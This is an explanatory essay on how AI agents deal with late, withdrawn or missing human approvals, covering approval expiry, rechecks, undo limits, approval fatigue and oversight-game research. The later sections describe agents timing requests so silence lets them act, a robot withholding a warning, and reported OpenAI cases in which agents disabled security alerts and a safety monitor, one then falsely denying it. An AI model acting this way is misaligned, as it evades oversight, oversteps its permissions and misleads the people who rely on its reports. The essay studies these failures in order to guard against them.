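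A refusal can also become outdated, for example if the manager refused because of the price and the price has since fallen. The agent can then ask again, but it is still not allowed to buy until the manager agrees. Following an outdated refusal might mean missing a bargain, which is less serious than following an outdated approval and spending money that nobody agreed to spend.

If the manager says no after the deputy has said yes, the company needs a rule about whose answer counts. Until someone settles the disagreement, the agent should usually hold the payment, since it can pay later but may not get the money back. Most invoices can wait an hour for this, whereas the fire engines in RIAACT often had no time to settle a disagreement.

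When an instruction changes, the agent has to decide how much work to redo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes going back to the first step that both had outside effects and conflicts with the new instruction. Here the agent would keep its comparison of suppliers and redo the order and whatever followed it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools and an older AI model, this rule scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as starting over (3.17). It discarded less than one completed step per run, compared with 11 for starting over. Agents that had the final instruction from the beginning scored 3.79, so a late change lowered quality with both methods.

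### When a late answer goes nowhere

An agent should not ignore a person's late answer. If it ignored the manager's late no, the payment would go out while the manager believed they had stopped it. Ignoring late answers is the simplest approach, and it can suit requests between programs. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, a program that gives up on a request should cancel it and ignore any response that arrives afterward. That is reasonable for a slow database, because the program can send the query again.

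One Cursor user reported a similar problem in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*. In a version from June 2026, the question panel stayed open after the time limit and still looked usable, but the agent ignored any answer submitted there. The chat then stayed stuck until the user pressed Stop. If the limit expired while the user was typing, the text disappeared.

Cursor's staff replied that recent versions no longer had this time limit. The user tried three more questions, but all of them timed out, and each time the agent received a false message that the user had skipped them. The staff passed the case to their engineers without identifying a cause. A single report can't show how many people had this problem, but the remedy is fairly simple. When a question expires, the program should either close it visibly or keep accepting answers and work out what each late answer can still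 change.

### From a yes to a payment

An agent's software needs six things to handle late answers safely. For the filters, they would work like this:

1. **A lasting record.** Before asking, the software saves the question, the time, the person and the facts it showed them, so that the answer can still find its request after a restart.
2. **An identifier.** This ties the answer to one exact action: 300 filters from this supplier for $9,000. A different quantity or price needs a new request.
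3. **An expiry time.** After this, a yes no longer permits the payment.
4. **A fresh check.** Just before paying, the software confirms the price, the budget and the supplier's status.
5. **Protection against acting twice.** One yes permits one payment.
6. **A prepared way back.** The software knows the supplier's cancellation terms before it orders.

When the manager approves the request at 3 pm, the software looks it up and finds that the approval covers $9,000 but the price is now $9,900. It cancels the approval and asks again, explaining what has changed.

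To set the expiry time, the software can estimate how soon the facts behind the approval will stop being true. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, divide the remaining safety margin by the recent rate of change. Suppose the manager's limit is $9,500 and the total has lately been moving by about $100 an hour. The $500 margin should then last five hours. Shraga and colleagues count from when the software collected the facts, which here is 8 am. The approval would expire at 1 pm, two hours before the manager gave it.

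They tested the idea in five simulators with automated approvers. Without a limit, 3.4% to 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong eight steps later, and the limit reduced this to 0% to 1.8%. Some of the improvement may come from blocking actions that were still acceptable. The estimate also fails when a value jumps, as the filter price did at noon, so an expiry time cannot replace the fresh check.

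*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around that check. The system separates an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an "allowance", which is the software's permission to act now. The software lists every fact the approval relied on and cancels the allowance if any of them changes, even if it later changes back. The final check and the action must happen together so that nothing can change between them.

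Their test used 42 cases they wrote themselves, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. Their system stopped 14 of the actions in time and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system caught none, but they had designed it never to recheck an approval, and they acknowledge that an ordinary check at the moment of action could catch many of the same changes. Their system also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, up from five, which is a serious drawback if that person is already slow to answer.

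### Checking again or reserving

A late yes can also fail because another agent has used up something the approved action needs. Suppose the workshop has $12,000 in its budget at 8 am, and another agent spends $4,000 of it at noon. When the manager approves the filters at 3 pm, they cost $9,000 and only $8,000 remains. The software could have set aside the $9,000 when it asked, and the other agent would have had to wait or spend less.

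Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, compared checking again at the end with reserving the money, in a simulation where other transfers competed for the same budgets. Checking again prevented overspending but voided every pending approval, because the competing transfers went through first, while reserving the money voided none. Reservations did not slow unrelated work with up to eight teams. With 64 teams, the prototype completed 12.4% of unrelated work during the wait when it reserved money and 18.0% when it only checked again.

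Reserving is therefore better if the manager will probably say yes and the money has no more urgent use. The reservation needs an expiry time too, or an unanswered request could tie up the money indefinitely. A supplier's promise to hold a quote until Friday protects the price in the same way.

### How one yes can lead to two payments

An agent that resumes after a long wait can repeat an action. In LangChain's software for building agents, a step that paused for an answer restarts from the beginning, so any code before the question runs again. If that code reserved the filters, the agent will reserve them twice unless the developer has prevented it.

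A lost reply can also lead an agent to pay twice. If the bank accepts a payment but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may send it again. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the software mark an approval as used just before the agent acts. If the software then crashes, the approval stays used, so the agent cannot pay again with it, though the supplier might go unpaid until someone checks.

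If the bank's system supports retry keys, the agent can safely retry a payment. It attaches the same unique code to every attempt, and the bank pays only once for each code.

### Guarded Commits

An agent can still bypass all these checks if it is able to make the payment directly. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, give the necessary password or key to a small separate program, which they call an adapter. A ledger stores each decision together with the evidence the reviewer saw, and the system can add to it but not alter past entries. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

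- The task passed through the right kind of approval on the route it actually took.
- The reviewer decided under the same version of the rules, and the same state of the ledger, that the system fixed at the start.
- The item is exactly the one the reviewer approved, including any edits they made.
- If the approval comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, that decision or rule validly covers this case.

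The adapter would block an order that the agent had changed to $9,900, because it would no longer match the record. But the four conditions do not include a general check on the outside world, so an order that stayed at $9,000 would still match the record even if the supplier went bankrupt at noon. A designer would have to add a check on the supplier.

The experiments tested only parts of this design. The program that checks for missing or unsuitable approval steps made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 271,035 records of people reviewing AI-written code, translations and writing suggestions. The system reconstructed the reviewed item exactly wherever the record included it.

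They then estimated how many reviews the system could skip by reusing earlier decisions and applying simple rules. For code, it could skip 8.5% of reviews and would disagree with the recorded decision in about 1% of those. For translations, it could skip 25% but would disagree in about 42% of those. The ledger helped them trace about half of the translation disagreements to a single rule.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that they did not compare the design with a deployed approval pipeline, and that their experiments show it is feasible, not that it works better in practice. The protection also depends on keeping the key away from the agent, but they note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can typically access the user's own credentials when they run commands.

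### What happens after people answer

In a November 2026 audit, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues tested whether existing software obeys the answers it receives. They ran each case from the same starting point with an approval and with a rejection, and judged the results by changes in the records, not by what the agent reported.

| What they tested | Approved work left unfinished | Rejected actions carried out |
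|---|---|---|
| Three AI models handling 100 retail cases each | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, software that pauses and resumes agents | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Public workflows built with the automation tool n8n | Not counted: they kept only workflows that acted on a yes | 4 of 59 |

In one of the seven unfinished approvals, the model found a price difference and asked again, as the filter agent should. In others, it mistakenly asked for approval it already had or mixed up two addresses.

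CrewAI's failures matter more for late answers because they occurred when a paused task resumed. The software had saved the approval but no longer listed the approved step as work to do. After a repair to its scheduler, CrewAI completed all 672 approvals. The runs repeated 42 retail tasks under chosen conditions, so CrewAI users should not expect to lose half of their approvals.

Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked the person's answer. They replied to a customer, queued a video for production or published a social media post whether or not the person had approved it. The fourth detected the rejection but recorded the item as "Approved". Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so 4 in 59 is not an estimate of the fault rate across all n8n workflows.

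The audit also tested changed circumstances with banking tasks in Agno, another framework for building agents. A person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up the reserve. The transfer went through anyway in all four cases with each model. In four more cases per model, the person withdrew one transfer and approved another, but the software carried out the withdrawn one before it read the new message. Storing an answer therefore isn't enough if an older approval is still waiting to run. The audit's failure counts exclude cases in which a timeout decided the outcome, so they don't measure how often agents go wrong after silence.

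### Work that can go ahead without an answer

An agent has less reason to wait before taking a step it can easily undo. Suppose it can draft the workshop's repair schedule assuming the manager will approve the filters. The draft saves three hours if the answer is yes and takes ten minutes to discard if it is no. Under the threshold that Horvitz used for LookOut, the agent should start if the chance of a yes is above 10 / (10 + 180), or about 5%.

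*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples here are from the workshop.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a price list | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft, with a saved copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Placing an order with a known cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
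| Hard to recover | Giving someone access to the supplier account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending confidential prices to a rival supplier | Never act alone |

These rules do not override a limit the user has set. If the manager wants to approve every order, the agent is not allowed to place an order without approval just because it can cancel the order later.

### Where an undo button misleads

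Deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. If the agent tells the mechanics that the filters will arrive on Friday, they may turn down other work before the agent sends a correction. The correction is a compensation, and it may come too late. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that an undo screen show which effects the agent cannot reverse, so that the user doesn't expect undo to restore everything.

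Disclosed data is harder still, because no correction can withdraw it. If the agent sends a rival supplier the confidential $30 price to get a better quote, the rival will still know the price even if the agent deletes the email. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible.

Provisional work also becomes harder to undo as other people build on it. Suppose the answer may take a day, and by then the mechanics will have used the draft schedule to promise dates to customers. Undoing it might take ten hours instead of ten minutes, so the draft would be worthwhile only if the chance of a yes were above 77%. The agent should label the schedule as provisional and record what depends on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that most could not identify which later decisions rested on a bad record.

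Even a successful undo can destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added an edit by someone else, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later work in all eight tests. A more careful method removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In a similar test with Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the command to undo the latest change removed a colleague's newer entry from the history and left the agent's in place.

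A late answer about the filters could cause the same problem. If the manager says no after the workshop has fitted 50 of them, the agent can return at most 250. It should ask for a refund on those and leave the fitted ones in place, because removing them would undo the mechanics' repairs. It should also tell the manager about the 50 it left.

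## Can taking decisions back weaken human control?

If an agent takes a decision back whenever nobody answers, people control it only while they are available. Someone who is asleep, in a meeting or out of range loses their authority for that time without choosing to. This may do little harm if the agent's goals match the person's. It is more dangerous if the agent gains from the person's absence, because the agent often chooses when to ask, how to word the request and how long to wait.

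### How a reward for finishing favors silence

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for every task it finishes, whatever the result is worth to its user. One task needs an action with a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −20, as in the earlier example about consent. The agent must ask first but may go ahead if no answer comes in time. If the user answers, they always allow a good action and stop a bad one.

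If q is the chance that the user answers in time, the agent earns 10(1 − 0.4q) points on average, and the action is worth 8q − 2 to the user. As q rises, the agent's reward falls while the value to the user rises. In the table, a user at their desk takes five minutes on average to reply. The last column shows a different rule, under which the agent earns nothing if it acts after getting no answer.

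| How the agent asks | Chance of an answer in time | Value to the user | Agent's reward for finishing | Reward if silence earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly, with a ten-minute limit | 86% | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| So unclearly that half the answers come too late | 43% | 1.5 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Clearly, with a one-minute limit | 18% | −0.6 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| At 3 am | 5% | −1.6 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

Under the first rule, the agent does best by asking at 3 am. Training an agent on such rewards will reinforce any habit that tends to go with unanswered questions, such as waiting until the evening to ask, even if nobody intends this. The example shows an incentive, which real agents may not act on.

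The new rule reverses the incentive, so the agent does best by asking clearly when the user is around. The rule must also give no points when the agent skips a request it should have made, or the agent will stop asking. The agent still earns 10 points for a yes and nothing for a no, so it gains by making a bad action look good. Rewarding the agent according to what the action turns out to be worth to the user would fix this too, but someone would have to judge the results, and a user who was too busy to answer may also be too busy for that. A simpler precaution is to let the user, not the agent, set the time limit and the hours for questions.

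### The harm done by waiting and by asking

An agent that can never act without an answer can do just as much damage. Suppose an agent detects a leak in a server room but needs the owner's approval to close the water valve. The leak does 50 points of damage a minute, and closing the valve by mistake would do 100. If the owner takes an hour to reply on average, waiting does 3,000 points of damage, and the owner loses the servers despite keeping control of the valve. The owner would probably have agreed in advance to let the agent close the valve. That agreement would have avoided the damage without treating silence as permission.

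Frequent requests also weaken control, because people stop looking closely at what they approve after approving many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them. The 97% alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because most individual requests are probably harmless.

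To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have tired sooner. Anthropic also reported the result while explaining why it had replaced most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers' stakes did not change during a session, so low stakes alone do not explain why they caught fewer commands later.

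If these rates hold elsewhere, asking less often can protect people better. Suppose an agent runs 100 commands and a dangerous one comes near the end. If the agent asks about all of them, the user has about a 5% chance of catching it. If the agent asks about only ten and the dangerous command is among them, the user might have a 17% chance of catching it. Asking about ten is therefore safer if those ten include the dangerous command more than about 30% of the time.

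Claude Code users also avoid constant permission requests by turning them off, as some Codex users did. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A product that requests approval for everything can therefore leave its users with less control than one that requests it for a few things.

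Even people who pay attention can miss an agent's mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents' coding work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied a lot from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. A request for approval is more useful if it includes evidence that could reveal a mistake, since the person may not know what to look for.

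### Limits that the agent may not cross

Users of the Electric Elves could protect themselves in advance by setting limits. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes four types. Of the examples in the table, the ban on noon meetings comes from real users, Scerri and colleagues suggest the ban on acting without asking, and the two requirements are invented.

| Type of limit | What it means | Example |
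|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent must have no chance of ever reaching this situation | The meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action | The agent must have no chance of taking this action in this situation | Acting without asking while the user is in the office at meeting time |
| Required state | The agent must be certain to reach this situation | The other participants know whether the user is coming |
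| Required action | The agent must be certain to reach this situation and take this action there | Asking the user before the meeting starts |

A prohibition on one step of a plan can also rule out earlier steps. Suppose the user is missing when a meeting should start, and a simplified version of Friday can only delay the meeting by 15 minutes, cancel it, or start without the user. The meeting is scheduled for 11:30, and the user has forbidden cancelling it, starting without them, or holding it at noon.

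1. If Friday delays the meeting and the user is still missing at 11:45, another delay would move it to noon. All three options are now forbidden, so Friday must never get into this situation.
2. At 11:30, a delay might lead to that situation, so Friday may not delay the meeting then either.
3. That leaves no permitted option at 11:30. Friday therefore must not accept an 11:30 meeting if there is any chance that its user will be late.

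The user probably did not mean to rule out meetings at 11:30. Prohibitions extend this far because the program counts any chance of a breach, even one in a thousand. Scerri and colleagues prove that their program respects every limit whenever there is a plan that does so. The proof depends on the program's model of events, so if the model leaves out the possibility that a colleague moves the meeting to noon by hand, the proof doesn't cover that case.

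When limits conflict, the program puts prohibitions first, requirements second and expected value last. If Friday cannot satisfy both a prohibition and a requirement, it obeys the prohibition and can notify the user of the conflict. The ranking works less well when every option might break a prohibition. The program then treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach as no better than a certain breach, and chooses between the options on other grounds. It would be safer to stop and alert the user, and the program could do this before the situation arises because it works out its plan in advance.

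Sometimes all of an agent's permitted options are harmful, even though none of them breaks a limit. If a user allows Friday to do nothing but ask in a certain situation, Friday will wait endlessly when the user doesn't answer, as the first Fridays did. The user can avoid this by also permitting something fairly harmless, such as telling the others to start.

Requiring an answer from the user does not help. Friday could keep asking until the user replies, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees a reply, even if one is almost certain to come eventually. The program treats such a loop as a failure to meet the requirement.

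### Why a high price is not a limit

A designer can instead set a large penalty for mistakes, as Friday's designers did for wrong cancellations. But the agent multiplies the penalty by its own estimate of the chance of a mistake. Suppose a wrong cancellation loses 1,000 points and a correct one gains 5. The agent will cancel if it estimates the chance of a mistake at below about 0.5%. If it estimates 0.1% when the true chance is 10%, it will expect to gain about 4 points but will lose about 95 on average.

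A prohibition would have stopped this agent however confident it was, but it would also have stopped the agent from cancelling a meeting in a burning building. Penalties therefore suit common decisions where the agent estimates its own mistakes well, and fixed limits suit decisions where it doesn't or where it lacks authority. Even a fixed limit depends partly on the agent's judgment, because a ban on cancelling important meetings fails if the agent doesn't recognise that a meeting is important.

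### The Oversight Game

If limits cannot cover every case, the agent has to choose when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies whether people can trust that choice. At every step the agent either acts or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts it or oversees it. In the main version, both receive the same reward, which is reduced by penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. The table shows a single dangerous step with the penalties from the paper's first test, which are 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

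| | The human trusts | The human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The dangerous action goes ahead: −50 | The dangerous action goes ahead: −50.1 |
| The agent asks | The dangerous action goes ahead: −50.1 | The human replaces or stops it: −0.2 |

The main result is that if the agent does better by acting alone at some step than by asking, the human does no worse. This needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a "Markov potential game", which means that whenever either side changes its own behavior, its own result changes by exactly as much as a single shared score. The human's result may also include a separate part that depends only on what the agent does. The second assumption is that this part does not fall when the agent stops asking, so the human gets no extra benefit from being asked.

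In the proof, if the agent gains by acting alone, the shared score must have risen by the same amount. The human's result changes by that rise plus the change in the separate part. Neither is negative, so the human's result cannot fall.

Both assumptions hold when the two sides have the same reward. The agent rewarded for finishing tasks breaks the first one. Suppose it acts alone and its user would let everything through. If the agent starts asking, its own result doesn't change. If the user then starts answering correctly, the user gains 8 points on average. If the agent then stops asking, it gains 4, and if the user goes back to letting everything through, the user's result doesn't change. Both are back where they started, but the shared score would have risen by 12, which is impossible. The main result fails too, because when the agent gains 4 points by no longer asking, the user loses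 8.

Small differences in reward can also add up. Overman and Bayati show that if each side's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by acting alone, where the discount factor γ determines how much later steps count. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 40 points. This is a worst case, but it shows that the guarantee weakens quickly over long tasks.

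The second result is that if the two sides have any safe strategies, one of these needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight alone without making the strategy unsafe. A large enough penalty can also make the best strategy safe, but the penalty must grow as accidents become rarer. With the values in the table and γ at 0.99, it must exceed 20 points if every unsafe strategy is certain to cause an accident, and 2,000 points if some have only a 1% chance of causing one.

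### When the overseer is absent

An absent human has the same effect in this game as one who always trusts, because the agent's action goes ahead even after it asks. The first result still holds but becomes useless. The agent saves 0.1 points by not asking, and the human is no worse off, because asking would not have prevented the accident. The second result may not apply, because there may be no safe strategy left.

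The human and the agent can also get stuck without oversight. If the human never oversees, the agent does best not to ask, and if the agent never asks, the human does best not to oversee, because overseeing takes effort and changes nothing. Both then get −50 when they could get −0.2, and neither can improve the result by changing only their own behavior.

A different default action would prevent this. If the agent stopped harmlessly when no one answered its question, asking an absent human would lose 0.1 points instead of 50.1, so the agent would ask.

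Overman and Bayati's tests avoided the problem because both sides were present throughout. In one test, they trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios about tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones. The two models learned to coordinate very well, but the test involved no real people.

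A person who is present but ignores requests can have the same effect as an absent one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that wants to take an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance this is dangerous. Taking the item is worth 430 points if safe and −840 if dangerous, or +49 on average, so the operator would let the robot go ahead if asked. The robot can see that the shelf is about to collapse. But asking loses 100 points and seems pointless, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf's contents fall into the aisle.

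If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it sees danger, they would treat any question as a warning and stop the robot. The warning becomes weaker if the robot also asks in safe cases. With Tong's figures, the operator should intervene if the chance of danger is above about 34%. If the robot always asks when there is danger, a question justifies stopping it unless it also asks in more than about 84% of safe cases.

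### Learning how much autonomy to use

So far the agent's authority has stayed the same from one task to the next. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that revises its authority using feedback from people. A delivery robot, for example, might have four levels of autonomy for crossing a road: let a person steer, ask before crossing, cross while a person watches, or cross alone.

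A competence-aware system chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. It combines a model of the task, a list of the autonomy levels allowed for each action in each situation, and a model of how people respond. According to *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), the plan may never use a level that the list rules out. A robot could therefore learn to cross quiet streets alone but still have to ask at a busy junction, where the list rules out crossing alone.

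The goal is for the agent to reach its competence, roughly the level of autonomy it would choose if it already knew how people would respond. In experiments by Basich and colleagues, the system quickly learned to operate at this level in almost all situations, which reduced unnecessary reliance on people. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the system will eventually reach its competence whatever it first believed about people's feedback. They left experiments with people and with a prototype self-driving car for future work.

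Their method of trying new levels safely is designed to have a human authority present. When nobody answers, the agent has no feedback to learn from, and recording silence as approval would mislead it. Suppose a user would approve 70% of an agent's proposals and is as likely to answer when they approve as when they don't.

| Share of proposals the user answers | Approval rate if silence counts as yes | Approval rate if the agent leaves silence out |
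|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 20% | 94% | 70% |
| 0% | 100% | No data |

If the agent may act alone once its approval rate reaches 90%, this user can lose control by answering fewer than a third of the agent's questions. The mistake is then hard to correct because an agent that acts alone stops asking and gets no more refusals. The agent should record silence separately from approvals and refusals, along with whether the request arrived and whether anyone opened it.

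Leaving unanswered proposals out of the approval rate can also introduce an error, though a safer one here. If people are twice as likely to answer when they object, a recorded approval rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 82%. The agent then asks more often than it needs to.

Even a clear yes may be weak evidence. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and its user approves every safe command and 86% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. A yes then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.86%. An agent that learned from thousands of such approvals would conclude that people trust it, even though they have mostly stopped reading its requests.

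### How experienced users change their supervision

People also revise an agent's autonomy themselves. Anthropic studied this in early 2026, using records from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which connects other companies' software to Claude. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

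These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, given how little Anthropic's testers noticed after 50 requests. But a user who approves everything in advance and then goes to bed has given up both forms of control, because nobody is there to interrupt.

The figures don't show that experience caused the change. People who found Claude unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have given it different work. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret because Anthropic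 counted them per turn. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions on average as new users', experienced users would have interrupted slightly less often per action.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. New users may start with the freedom that earlier users granted gradually, while having less experience of where Claude goes wrong.

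### Instructions mistaken for permission

An agent can also take authority that nobody meant to give it by reading too much into an ordinary instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two such cases from its internal coding work. In the first, which it dated to 3 October, an agent was working on a repair. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, the company's chat program. The agent took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team.

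In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new system. It removed the program's safety monitor to match existing code that it was copying, then falsely told its user that it had not.

Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI as saying that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. So they recognised a question about their authority and settled it themselves in the way that let the work continue. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. It was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

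Neither case involved an unanswered question or a timeout, and two cases cannot show how common the behavior is. But an agent that interprets an instruction about Slack messages as permission to mute security alerts could easily interpret a lack of reply as permission too. OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder for its models to disable, which would work like one of the fixed limits in the Electric Elves. The false denial is a separate problem for anyone who adjusts an agent's autonomy according to its record, because a user who relied on the agent's own report would have counted keeping the monitor in its favor.
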